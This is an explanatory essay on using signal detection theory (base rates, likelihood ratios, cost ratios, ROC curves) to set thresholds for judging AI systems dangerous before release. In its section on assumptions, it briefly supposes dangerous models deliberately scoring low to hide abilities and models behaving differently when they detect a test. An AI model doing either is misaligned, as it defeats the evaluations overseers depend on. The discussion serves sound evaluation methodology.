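# When to judge an AI system dangerous: thresholds from base rates, likelihood ratios and error costs

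## The two errors and the quantities that describe them

Before a company releases an AI system, someone has to judge whether it is safe enough, and the evidence is rarely conclusive. Testers may have drawn out a few harmful answers, or none. An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) may have exceeded its instructions in a trial. The developer, or a regulator with authority over the release, must use such evidence to decide whether to treat the system as dangerous (delay it, restrict it, withdraw it) or let it proceed. Signal detection theory describes such choices and gives a rule for making them. Engineers first used its tools in the Second World War to judge how well radar distinguished enemy planes from noise.

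The bar for judging an AI system dangerous can be set too high or too low, and the two errors harm different people. In the autumn of 2026, developers repeatedly had to decide whether to hold back a model. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to balance that against unauthorized behaviour. Two days later, Google kept its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Governments may face the same decision. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, described a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to block models that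 reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

### Misses and false alarms

A miss occurs when a dangerous system proceeds. A false alarm occurs when the developer or regulator treats a safe system as dangerous. These two errors and the two correct decisions are the four possible outcomes.

| | Treat as dangerous | Let proceed |
|---|---|---|
| System is dangerous | Hit | Miss |
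| System is safe | False alarm | Correct pass |

A test's hit rate is the share of dangerous systems it flags, and its miss rate is one minus the hit rate. Its false-alarm rate is the share of safe systems it flags. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate have different denominators, so they need not add up to any fixed total, and neither gives the share of flags that are correct.

Moving the threshold of a test changes both rates together. *Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with a hypothetical test for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, based only on the pressure inside the eye. If doctors treat readings of 20 or more as positive, they catch 90% of people with glaucoma but also wrongly flag 50% of healthy people. At a cutoff of 35, they wrongly flag very few healthy people but miss more than half of those with glaucoma. The best cutoff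 depends on how common the disease is and on the cost of each error. Doctors would need a better test to reduce both errors at once.

### Base rate, odds and likelihood ratio

The base rate, or prior probability, π, is the probability that a system is dangerous before anyone considers the evidence. Calculations are easier with the prior odds, O = π/(1 − π), which are the probability that the system is dangerous divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 50% gives odds of 1, and 90% gives odds of 9. When the probability is small, the odds are nearly equal to it.

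Suppose that 1 AI system in 1,000 is dangerous, meaning that releasing it with its present safeguards would lead to serious harm that holding it back would prevent. The prior odds are then 1 to 999. Suppose also that a test flags 90% of dangerous systems and 5% of safe ones. These are round numbers for easy arithmetic, not estimates.

How much should a flag change the judgement? The likelihood ratio, written Λ, answers this. It is the probability of the evidence if the system is dangerous, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the system is safe. For a flag it is simply the hit rate over the false-alarm rate:

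Λ(flag) = 0.90 / 0.05 = 18

A pass is evidence too. Dangerous systems pass 10% of the time and safe ones 95% of the time:

Λ(pass) = 0.10 / 0.95 ≈ 0.105

A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally probable either way and so carries no information. A ratio above 1 is evidence of danger, and a ratio below 1 is evidence of safety. Some writers, including Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009) in *Likelihood ratios*, prefer to invert the second ratio, dividing the probability of a pass among the healthy by its probability among the sick. That would give about 9.5 here, in favour of safety. Both conventions carry the same information, but a reader who confuses them will get the direction of the evidence wrong.

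Bayes' rule joins the prior odds to the likelihood ratio. By the definition of conditional probability, the probability of danger given evidence E equals π times the probability of E under danger, divided by the overall probability of E. The probability of safety given E has the same form and the same divisor. Dividing the first by the second cancels that divisor and leaves the rule in its odds form:

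posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In the example, a flag raises the odds of danger from 1/999 to 18/999, a posterior probability of about 1.8%, so most systems this test flags are safe. A pass lowers the probability to about 1 in 9,500.

By the same arithmetic, judging a test by its likelihood ratio alone can mislead. Parikh and colleagues consider a patient in southern India, where about 2.5% of people over 40 have the most common form of glaucoma. The patient tests positive on an imaging test with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. They put the resulting probability of disease at 37.5%, which they compare unfavourably with a coin toss. (They round the prior odds up to 0.03; without the rounding, the probability is 34%.) Yet their own guide describes any ratio above 10 as a large and often conclusive increase in the likelihood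 of disease. The increase here is large, but whether it is conclusive depends on the base rate, which is not part of the likelihood ratio.

That separation is also useful because a tester can measure a likelihood ratio in one population and apply it to another where the disease is rarer or more common. But Parikh and colleagues note that hit rates fall when the disease is mild or early. Similarly, a hit rate measured on blatantly dangerous AI systems would presumably overstate how often the test catches systems whose dangerous behaviour is subtle.

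### The cost ratio and the rule

The remaining quantity is the cost ratio, L. It is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, with each cost measured against the correct decision in the same state:

L = (cost of a miss − cost of a hit) / (cost of a false alarm − cost of a correct pass)

Subtracting the costs of correct decisions can change the cost ratio a good deal. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) reproduces published costs for the diagnosis of lead poisoning: $6,159 for a miss, $4,361 for a hit, $168 for a false alarm and $63 for a correct pass. The cost ratio is therefore (6,159 − 4,361)/(168 − 63), or about 17. Without the subtractions, it would be 6,159/168, or about 37. The subtractions are needed because lead poisoning is expensive even when the doctor finds it, and the decision can affect only the part of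 the cost that finding it would save.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) defines L as the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. This in effect assigns no cost to either correct decision, although holding back a dangerous model also costs its developer a delay. If a justified delay costs as much as an unnecessary one, subtracting that cost from the cost of deploying an unsafe model lowers L by exactly 1. The reduction hardly matters when L is 100 but matters a lot when L is 2.

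To minimize the expected cost of the decision, the rule is to treat the system as dangerous when the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds 1/(L·O). In the example, O is 1/999, so the threshold is 999/L. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 18, so it justifies holding the system back only if a miss is more than about 55 times as costly as a false alarm.

Kaur applies the same formula to red-team evaluations, in which testers attack a model to provoke harmful output, and considers a regulator who regards an unsafe deployment as 100 times as bad as a delay. If the regulator starts from even odds of danger, the threshold is 0.01, and the regulator holds the model back unless the evidence favours safety by a factor of 100. With the base rate of 1 in 1,000, the threshold rises to about 10, and the regulator allows deployment unless the evidence favours danger by that factor, even though the regulator's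 values are the same. People who disagree about whether the regulator is too cautious will not settle the matter if they are assuming different base rates without noticing.

### Where the inputs come from

A test yields a likelihood ratio only if someone has run it on systems whose true state is already known. Kaur calls for a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, so that testers can measure the hit rate, which is how often their procedure brings that capability out. They also need the false-alarm rate, which Kaur considers harder to measure because it requires models that are in fact acceptable. The hit rate is little use without it. Kaur compares two hypothetical attack procedures that both draw harmful output from 90% of unsafe models. One also succeeds against 10% of safe models, and the other against 85%. A success with the first has a likelihood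 ratio of 9, while a success with the second has a ratio of 1.06 and so is almost no evidence that a model is unsafe. The "attack success rates" that developers often publish do not distinguish these procedures. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable reference models, but almost none report the resulting rate.

Base rates come from field records where those exist. Kaivanto and Steel describe how medical researchers take a representative sample of the population and establish each person's true state by the best available method, sometimes an autopsy. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to count released systems or user requests and later check which ones did harm. Such counts are feasible for common harms. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Kaur describes the base rates as "contested and largely unmeasured", and the only option is to survey experts.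 A survey measures what experts believe, which may not match the actual frequency.

Two reviewers of an AI system can accept the same test report and still reach opposite conclusions, without either making a reasoning error, if they started with different prior probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) notes that scientists often design experiments so that everyone can agree on the likelihoods, in which case any remaining dispute about what the results show must come from the priors.

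Costs are value judgements that no test or record can supply, although records can show how much harm past failures did. Kaivanto and Steel note that work on signal detection leaves the user to bring the cost figures from outside statistics. They cite a 1971 study in which Lusted derived a cost ratio of 400 for tuberculosis by asking physicians about the worth of correct diagnoses and the cost of errors. The factors to weigh included the value to the patient and to society, as well as the physician's fee, self-esteem and reputation with colleagues. Kaivanto and Steel ask whether a threshold should reflect the costs to the patient, the doctor, the hospital or the insurer. The question is at least as awkward for AI. Amodei, quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), wrote of accepting "costly delays to both commercial release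 and internal deployment". The developer bears the costs of delay directly, but much of the cost of a miss falls on other people.

### Three meanings of danger

People use the word "danger" for at least three different questions about AI, and each question has its own base rate.

One question is whether a particular system, meaning a model together with its safeguards, is dangerous. The base rate is then the share of comparable systems that are dangerous in some stated sense. Developers define danger in different ways. The 2026 text of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company's rules for handling riskier models, ties heightened mitigations to capability thresholds. One threshold concerns a model's ability to do AI research. In February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder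 and more subjective. So even when danger is clearly defined, the available evidence may become less able to distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones.

Another question is whether a particular request will cause harm. Anthropic's page also describes classifiers, smaller models that screen users' messages and the AI system's replies in real time. For this question, the base rate is the share of requests that would lead to harm, which depends heavily on who the users are. A dangerous system may receive almost entirely harmless requests, while a safe one may receive many malicious requests and refuse them. Kaur stresses that a harm rate per prompt is not a property of the model, because it changes with how testers provoke the model, how they score its answers and which prompts they sample.

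Whether AI will cause a catastrophe by some date is a question about the whole world. History will run only once, so there is no population of cases in which to count catastrophes. The "base rate" for this question is therefore a degree of belief, and it means little without the date and a definition of catastrophe.

Using one of these numbers in place of another can ruin a calculation. Suppose a reviewer believes that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century and uses that 10% as the prior for the system under review. The prior odds are then 1 to 9, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 18 raises them to 2 to 1, and the reviewer concludes that the system has a 67% probability of being dangerous. The running example, which used the base rate for systems, gave 1.8%. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer that a whole collection of systems is very probably safe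 because each one is. If 1 system in 1,000 is dangerous and developers release 500 of them, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 39%, assuming that the systems are independent.

The questions are related. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. Those classifiers judge requests, but how well they do so helps determine whether the whole system, including its safeguards, is dangerous to release.

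## Deriving the best threshold

The rule of treating a system as dangerous when the likelihood ratio exceeds 1/(L·O) follows from minimizing the expected cost of the decision. *Introduction to Detection Theory* (Nowak, 2011) derives it for engineering students in a few lines.

### Minimizing expected cost

A decision rule divides all the results a test could produce into two groups. If the result falls in one group, the decision-maker treats the system as dangerous. If it falls in the other, the system proceeds. Let H be the hit rate of the rule and F its false-alarm rate, and let C stand for the cost of each outcome. The expected cost is then

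π·[H·C(hit) + (1 − H)·C(miss)] + (1 − π)·[F·C(false alarm) + (1 − F)·C(pass)]

There are far too many possible rules to compare one by one, but nobody needs to, because each possible result x makes its own separate contribution to the total. If the rule is to treat systems with result x as dangerous, the contribution is

π·P(x | dangerous)·C(hit) + (1 − π)·P(x | safe)·C(false alarm)

If the rule is to let them proceed, it is

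π·P(x | dangerous)·C(miss) + (1 − π)·P(x | safe)·C(pass)

The choice made for one result has no effect on the contribution of any other. The cheapest rule overall is therefore the one that takes the smaller contribution for every result. Treating the system as dangerous is cheaper when

P(x | dangerous) / P(x | safe) > [(1 − π)/π] × [C(false alarm) − C(pass)] / [C(miss) − C(hit)]

The left side is the likelihood ratio, Λ. The first factor on the right is 1/O and the second is 1/L, so the condition is Λ > 1/(L·O). A cost that is the same whatever the decision, such as the price of running the test, cancels.

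The last step of the algebra depends on Nowak's assumption that errors do more harm than correct decisions. If holding back a dangerous system did more harm than releasing it, no evidence could justify holding it back.

Suppose that a test of AI systems has three possible results, with these made-up frequencies:

| Result | Dangerous systems | Safe systems | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful answers | 10% | 94% | 0.11 |
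| Ambiguous answers | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| Clearly harmful answers | 60% | 1% | 60 |

With the earlier base rate of 1 in 1,000 and cost ratio of 100, the threshold is about 10. Only clearly harmful answers have a likelihood ratio above it. Counting cases gives the same result. Among a million systems, 300 dangerous ones and 49,950 safe ones give ambiguous answers. Holding them back would prevent 300 misses, which are as bad as 30,000 false alarms, but would cause 49,950 false alarms. Holding back the 600 dangerous systems and 9,990 safe ones that give clearly harmful answers would prevent harm equal to 60,000 false alarms and cause only 9,990.

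Two simpler rules are special cases, as Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, points out. If the two errors are equally bad, L is 1, and the rule is to choose whichever state is more probable given the evidence. If the prior odds are also even, the threshold is 1, and the rule is to choose the state that makes the evidence more probable. Neither suits airport baggage screening, where bombs are very rare, which raises the threshold, and missing one is disastrous, which lowers it. (Readers who consult Landy should know that the "prior odds" there are the odds that no signal is present, the inverse of O.)

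### The same threshold as a probability

A decision-maker who has already worked out the posterior probability of danger, p, can compare the two expected costs directly. Treating the system as dangerous costs p·C(hit) + (1 − p)·C(false alarm), and letting it proceed costs p·C(miss) + (1 − p)·C(pass). The first is smaller when

p/(1 − p) > 1/L, or equivalently p > 1/(1 + L)

This is the action probability. With L = 100 it is 1/101, or just under 1%, so a developer who follows the rule will often hold back systems that are probably safe.

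The base rate no longer appears in the formula because p already takes it into account. Multiplying both sides of Λ > 1/(L·O) by O gives the posterior odds on the left and 1/L on the right. A regulator can therefore set the action probability from the costs alone and use the same figure for every kind of system, but still needs a base rate to work out whether a given system exceeds it. In the example, ambiguous answers imply a 0.6% probability of danger, which is too low to act on. If 1 system in 100 were dangerous, the same answers would imply a probability of 5.7%, and the regulator should hold the system back. Demanding a higher action probability because danger is rare would count the base rate twice.

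### Limiting false alarms instead

People who dispute the base rate or refuse to put numbers on the costs can still agree on a limit for one kind of error and try to make the other as rare as possible. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, found the test that does this. Their result, now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, is that no test with a given false-alarm rate has a higher hit rate than the one that flags a system when Λ exceeds a constant k, where k is set to give that false-alarm rate.

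To prove this, let A be the set of results flagged by this test, and let B be the set flagged by a rival test with the same false-alarm rate. Results in both sets add equally to both hit rates, so only the other results can make the hit rates differ. Since the false-alarm rates are equal, the rest of A and the rest of B have the same probability, q, when the system is safe. Every result in the rest of A has a likelihood ratio above k, so the rest of A has a probability of at least k·q when the system is dangerous. Every result in the rest of B lies outside A and has a likelihood ratio of at most k, so the rest of B has a probability of at most k·q when the system is dangerous. The rival's hit rate therefore cannot be higher.

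Neyman and Pearson gave an example of a reasonable-looking test that does worse than the best one. An investigator takes five measurements from a normal population with a known average and wants to detect whether the population is more spread out than it should be. The best test uses the squared distances of the measurements from the known average. Neyman and Pearson suspected that many investigators instead used distances from the sample average, which throws away information. When both tests have a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best test misses a doubling of the standard deviation 42% of the time, and the other misses it 49%.

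Minimizing expected cost and limiting false alarms lead to the same family of tests. Both compare the likelihood ratio with a constant, k, and differ only in how the decision-maker chooses it. Fixing a false-alarm rate therefore also fixes k, and that choice minimizes expected cost only if L·O equals 1/k. Neyman and Pearson left the investigator to decide how to balance false alarms against misses. They recalled Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should require for a conviction, and observed that the answer depends on the punishment and on the danger from released criminals.

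Their guarantee is also weaker than that of the expected-cost argument. They thought a test based on probability could not give valuable evidence about whether a particular hypothesis was true, but could give a rule of behaviour that would not be wrong too often over many uses. This guarantee suits a filter that screens millions of messages. It is less helpful to a regulator who will judge a handful of powerful models in a year and wants to know what to do about one of them. The expected-cost rule applies to a single case, but only for someone willing to supply a base rate and a cost ratio.

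### One receiver for several definitions of "best"

*Statistical Decision Theory* traces the table of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections to wartime decisions such as whether to drop a depth charge on a possible enemy submarine. By the early 1950s, the ideal detector had several competing definitions. Neyman and Pearson's approach fixed the false-alarm rate. The physicist Arnold Siegert's "ideal observer" minimized the total number of errors. Philip Woodward and Ian Davies, who worked on radar, wanted a receiver to report the probability that a signal was present.

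Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, showed that the same receiver is best under all of these definitions. They considered an observer who receives a varying voltage for a fixed time and must decide whether it is noise alone or noise plus a signal. The best receiver outputs the likelihood ratio of the voltage. An observer who must answer yes or no picks an operating level and answers yes when the output exceeds it. The level depends on the permissible false-alarm rate, the prior probabilities and the relative importance of the errors.

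This result is useful because testers can work out how strongly the evidence favours danger without knowing who will use their report or what that person cares about. A cautious regulator and an impatient developer can then apply different thresholds to the same likelihood ratio.

Peterson and Birdsall belonged to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan. According to Acoustics Today (2021), their colleague Wilson Tanner applied the mathematics to psychology, where he, John Swets and David Green used it to study how people detect faint sounds and other stimuli.

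### The ROC curve

Peterson and colleagues plotted the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, producing the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* (Metz, 1979) explains the curve for people who read medical scans. It runs from the lower left corner, where the threshold is so strict that a reader calls almost nothing positive, to the upper right corner, where the reader calls everything positive. A more informative test has a curve higher and further to the left. The curve does not depend on how common the disease is, because the hit rate is calculated only from sick patients and the false-alarm rate only from healthy ones.

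Suppose a developer relaxes a test slightly, so that it also flags the result x. The hit rate rises by P(x | dangerous) and the false-alarm rate by P(x | safe). The slope of the curve is the first increase divided by the second, which is the likelihood ratio of x. A developer who relaxes a likelihood-ratio test adds results in order, starting with those that most strongly indicate danger. The slope therefore falls steadily from left to right, and at each point it equals the threshold in use.

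The best operating point is therefore where the slope equals 1/(L·O). Only to the left of that point, where the slope is steeper, does relaxing the test prevent enough misses to justify the extra false alarms. Tanner's *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data* gives a different proof, by Fox, of the same result. Fox showed that the test that maximizes H − W·F, where W is the weight on false alarms, flags results with a likelihood ratio of at least W. The expected cost given earlier is lowest when H − F/(L·O) is highest, so W is 1/(L·O).

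Metz's hypothetical example shows why the operating point matters. Two tests are each tried on 200 sick patients and 1,000 healthy ones. Test A has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, while test B has 40% and 4%. Both are correct for about 87% of the patients. The line through their two points on the graph has a slope of (0.70 − 0.40)/(0.10 − 0.04) = 5. With the tests as they stand, A is therefore better if the threshold 1/(L·O) is below 5, and B is better if it is above 5. Overall accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, so L = 1, and the prior odds among these patients are O = 1/5. The threshold is then exactly 5, which is why the tests are equally accurate. If a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 0.5, and A would be clearly better.

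Researchers often summarize a detector by the area under its ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous system scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counted as half. This area does not depend on where anyone sets the threshold, so it cannot help anyone choose one. That independence is useful for measuring accuracy. *Indices of Discrimination Accuracy* notes that the decision criterion varies between people and within one person over time, and that it will distort measures of accuracy unless researchers isolate it.

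The area under the ROC curve also can't determine which of two detectors to use. Suppose one flags 40% of dangerous systems and no safe ones, and another flags every dangerous system and 60% of safe ones. Both have an area of 0.70. If the threshold is 10, only the first is useful. Flags from the second have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, so the developer should ignore them. If the threshold is 0.1, only the second is useful, because it safely clears 40% of the safe systems. A pass from the first has a likelihood ratio of 0.6, so the developer should hold back even the systems that pass.

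Metz warns that a reader whose threshold varies from case to case does worse than the test allows. Someone who switches at random between a strict and a lenient threshold gets the average of two points on the curve, which lies below the curve because the curve bends downward.

### Two normal distributions

The formulas become easy to use when a test gives each system a score and the scores follow two normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same spread. Landy measures scores in standard deviations from the average safe system. Safe systems then have an average of 0 and dangerous systems an average of d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two groups. Dividing one bell curve by the other and taking logarithms gives

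ln Λ(x) = d′·x − d′²/2

The likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score, so the rule reduces to a single cutoff on the score. Setting Λ equal to the threshold and solving for x gives

cutoff = d′/2 + ln(threshold)/d′

The first term is the point halfway between the two averages, where the evidence favours neither side. The second moves the cutoff up or down according to the base rate and the costs.

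For a test with d′ = 2, a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and L = 100, the likelihood-ratio threshold is 9.99. Its natural logarithm is 2.30, so the cutoff score is 1 + 2.30/2 = 2.15. This is 0.15 standard deviations above the average for dangerous systems and 2.15 above the average for safe ones, so 44% of dangerous systems and 1.6% of safe systems exceed it.

The best cutoff in this case misses more than half of all dangerous systems, but lowering it to the halfway point would be worse than using no test. The hit rate would rise to 84%, but the false-alarm rate would rise to 16%. If each false alarm costs one unit and correct decisions cost nothing, the total cost for a million systems is about 72,000 with the best cutoff, 100,000 if all of them are released without a test, and about 174,000 with the halfway cutoff.

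Because ln(threshold) equals −ln(O) − ln(L), the base rate and the cost ratio have separate, additive effects on the cutoff. Here the rarity of danger raises it by 3.45 from the halfway point, and the cost ratio lowers it by 2.30. Each tenfold increase in L lowers it by a further 1.15:

| L | Threshold | Cutoff | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 4.45 | 0.7% | 0.0004% |
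| 10 | 99.9 | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 9.99 | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |

A better test improves both rates. With d′ = 3 and L = 100, the best cutoff gives a hit rate of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. With d′ = 1, the evidence is so weak that the best cutoff catches fewer than 4% of dangerous systems.

The formula also shows how much worse than a false alarm someone must consider a miss for a conventional limit on false alarms to be the best choice. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, a developer sets the cutoff at 1.645, where the likelihood ratio is about 3.6 if d′ = 2. If 1 system in 1,000 is dangerous, this cutoff is best only for someone who considers a miss about 275 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1 in 10 is dangerous, it is best for someone who considers a miss about 2.5 times as bad. Using the 5% limit in both situations therefore implies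 very different judgments about how bad a miss is, probably without anyone having chosen them.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that the probability of every result is known for both dangerous and safe systems. *Concentration and ROC Curves, Revisited* (2021) states that the likelihood-ratio rule is optimal as long as both distributions are completely specified. Rudnick, in *Detection in Non-Gaussian Background*, observed that the theory Peterson and colleagues summarized requires a probability distribution with as many dimensions as there are numbers needed to describe the input. If the noise is normally distributed, a few measurable quantities determine the whole distribution. Otherwise, an engineer may have no practical way to obtain it.

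The difficulty is worst at high thresholds, where data are scarce. In the example with a cutoff of 2.15, testers who tried 100 safe systems would expect only one or two to score above it, so they could hardly tell a false-alarm rate of 1.6% from one twice as high. They would have to assume that the bell curve holds where they had almost no observations.

Whether a single cutoff works depends on the distributions. Schniter (2002), in *Hypothesis Testing*, warns students not to assume that it will, because the results that justify a flag may lie in separate regions. Suppose that safe systems get middling scores on a test of hacking skill, while dangerous systems either score very high or deliberately score very low to hide their ability. Both extremes then have high likelihood ratios, and a developer who flags only high scores will miss the dangerous systems that score low.

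"Dangerous" may also cover several kinds of system, each with its own distribution of scores. Neyman and Pearson studied the general form of this problem. If the alternatives all shift the average score in the same direction, by any amount, one test is best against all of them at a given false-alarm rate. If the shift can go either way, or if both the average and the spread can change, there may be no such test. The investigator must then compromise, and Neyman and Pearson acknowledged that this might require taking the prior probabilities of the alternatives into account. The expected-cost approach averages the distributions of the different kinds, weighting each by how common it is and, if some kinds do more harm, by the cost of missing it, so the result depends on how accurate those weights are.

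Costs must also add up across decisions. Neyman and Pearson remarked that when an investigator wrongly rejects a true hypothesis, it does not matter which sample led to the error, only how often such errors happen. They conceded in a footnote that this could change if the investigator meant to use the accepted samples for some further purpose. With AI systems, it often does matter which one is misjudged, because missing a dangerous system with a hundred million users is presumably worse than missing one that a few researchers use. An easy remedy is to give each system its own L and therefore its own threshold.

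A limit on resources requires a bigger change. In the normal example, the best cutoff produces about 16,000 flags per million systems. If reviewers can handle only 5,000, the developer should still rank systems by likelihood ratio but must raise the threshold from 10 to about 24. The method fails when the cost of one error depends on the others. For example, two released systems might be dangerous only in combination, or a second accident might do far more damage than the first because the public had already lost patience. The decision-maker then has to consider all the decisions together instead of minimizing the cost of each result separately. The method also fails when a single miss could be so catastrophic that there would be no later decisions to average it with.

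Finally, the derivation assumes that the evidence stays the same whatever rule the decision-maker adopts. This holds for radar, where moving the threshold does not change the noise, but a developer who knows the pass mark may train a model until it scores just below it, and a capable model may behave differently when it detects a test. Suppose that, as a result, the average score of dangerous systems in the normal example falls by one standard deviation. At the old cutoff of 2.15, the hit rate drops from 44% to 12%, while the false-alarm rate stays at 1.6%. The total cost per million systems rises to about 103,000, slightly more than the cost of releasing everything untested. Recalculating the cutoff for d′ = 1 lowers the cost only to about 99,000, so the test has lost nearly all its value. A developer who kept relying on the old ROC curve would not notice the loss, because that curve describes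 how dangerous systems scored before there was an incentive to lower their scores.

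## What rarity does to an alarm

A developer looking at a flag wants to know how likely the flagged system is to be dangerous. The formula in Vrieze (2016), *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, a set of lecture slides on psychological diagnosis, divides the correct flags by all the flags. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, it is

share of correct flags = π·H / [π·H + (1 − π)·F]

In the running example, with its base rate of 1 in 1,000, hit rate of 90% and false-alarm rate of 5%, the share is the 1.8% found earlier, so about 98% of flags are false. The same test gives very different results at other base rates:

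| Base rate | Share of correct flags | False flags per correct flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 5.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 55.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18% | 555.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.018% | 5,555.5 |

Once danger is rare, the share of flags that are correct falls almost in proportion to the base rate. When the base rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, correct flags per million systems drop from 9,000 to 900, while false flags hardly change because nearly all the systems are safe at either rate.

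Even a test that never misses a case can produce mostly false alarms when the condition is rare. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes a blood test that detects every case of a disease affecting 1 person in 1,000 and wrongly flags only 1% of healthy people. A randomly chosen person who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease. The article also cites the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where police face-recognition software scanned about 170,000 fans and flagged 2,470, 2,297 of them wrongly.

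### When a test does worse than no test

If danger is rare enough, someone who calls every system safe will almost always be right. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, made this the standard for psychological tests, arguing that a test is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They complained that they could seldom tell whether published tests met the standard, because base rates were "virtually never reported".

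The condition takes two lines of algebra. When fewer than half of systems are dangerous, calling all of them safe is correct with probability 1 − π. Following the test is correct with probability π·H + (1 − π)·(1 − F). The test does better when

π·H > (1 − π)·F, or equivalently H/F > 1/O

So the likelihood ratio of a flag must exceed the odds that the system is safe, which means more than half of flags must be correct. This is the general rule with L = 1. In the running example, a flag has a likelihood ratio of only 18, while the odds of safety are 999 to 1. Following the test is correct 95% of the time, compared with 99.9% for ignoring it.

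This can happen even when base rates aren't tiny. Vrieze gives figures for the F scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. The scale counts unusual answers, and psychologists treat a high score as a possible sign that someone is exaggerating symptoms. With a cutoff of 90, it caught every case in the data but also flagged 32% of the other people. At a base rate of 45%, the scale classified 82% of people correctly, compared with 55% for assuming that no one was a case. At a base rate of 16%, it classified only 74% correctly, compared with 84% for the same assumption. Raising the cutoff to 100 cut the false-alarm rate to 19% and raised the scale's accuracy at the lower base rate to 84%, equal to that of the assumption. The tie follows from the condition, because the likelihood ratio of a flag was then 1/0.19, or about 5.3, and the odds against being a case were also about 5.3 to 1.

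### False alarms that are worth heeding

It follows from arithmetic that most alarms about a rare danger are false. This justifies ignoring them only if misses do little enough harm. Judging people by how many of their decisions are correct assumes that a miss is no worse than a false alarm.

Mossman (2000), in *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, explains the difference with an airport metal detector. The alarm sounds for 99.9% of armed passengers and 10% of unarmed ones. If 1 passenger in 1,000 carries a weapon, about 99% of alarms are false, and the detector is right about 90% of the time. A detector that never sounded would be right 99.9% of the time, yet no airport would prefer it. Mossman observes that most passengers regard a false alarm as a minor inconvenience that makes flying safer.

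The burden of a false alarm depends on what happens after it. In 1972, before metal detectors were in general use, security staff decided that Mossman fitted the profile of a hijacker and searched him. He notes that if every alarm led to a full search, passengers would have to arrive several hours early. Each false alarm would then be much more burdensome, even though the detector was the same.

In the running example, holding back flagged systems delays about 55 safe ones for each dangerous one stopped, so it is justified once L exceeds about 55. Among systems that pass, there are about 9,490 safe ones for each dangerous one, so if L is above about 9,490, even a pass does not justify release.

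The test therefore changes the decision only when L is between about 55 and 9,490. The following costs are for a million systems, with each false alarm costing 1 unit and correct decisions costing nothing:

| L | Release all | Follow the test | Hold back all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20,000 | 51,950 | 999,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 59,950 | 999,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 149,950 | 999,000 |
| 20,000 | 20,000,000 | 2,049,950 | 999,000 |

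The developer should release everything when L = 20 and hold everything back when L = 20,000. The test is not worth running in either case. It reduces expected loss most, compared with the better of those two blanket policies, when L is close to 999. The two policies then have about the same expected loss, so without the test the developer has no good way to choose between them.

A different base rate moves both limits of the range, but the upper limit is always 171 times the lower one, because that is the likelihood ratio of a flag divided by that of a pass. If 1 system in 10 is dangerous, the range runs from 0.5 to 85.5, so a regulator with L = 100 should hold back even the systems that pass. For that regulator, the test is useful only at base rates between about 1 in 1,800 and 8.7%.

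Medical researchers have found a similar range using a different method. *The indication area of a diagnostic test. Part I* (2015) measures the gain in diagnostic certainty and concludes that testing is not indicated when the prior probability of disease is low, as in screening, or high. But a small gain in certainty about a severe danger can still be worth having. What counts as a low prior depends on L.

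Vrieze shows how much invented costs can change the decision whether to hospitalize a patient with about a 1% risk of suicide. If a miss costs 225 and an unnecessary hospital stay costs 100, the expected cost is 2.25 without admission and 99 with it, so the doctor should not admit the patient. If the costs are 1,000 and 1 and the risk is unchanged, the expected cost is 10 without admission and 0.99 with it, so the doctor should admit the patient.

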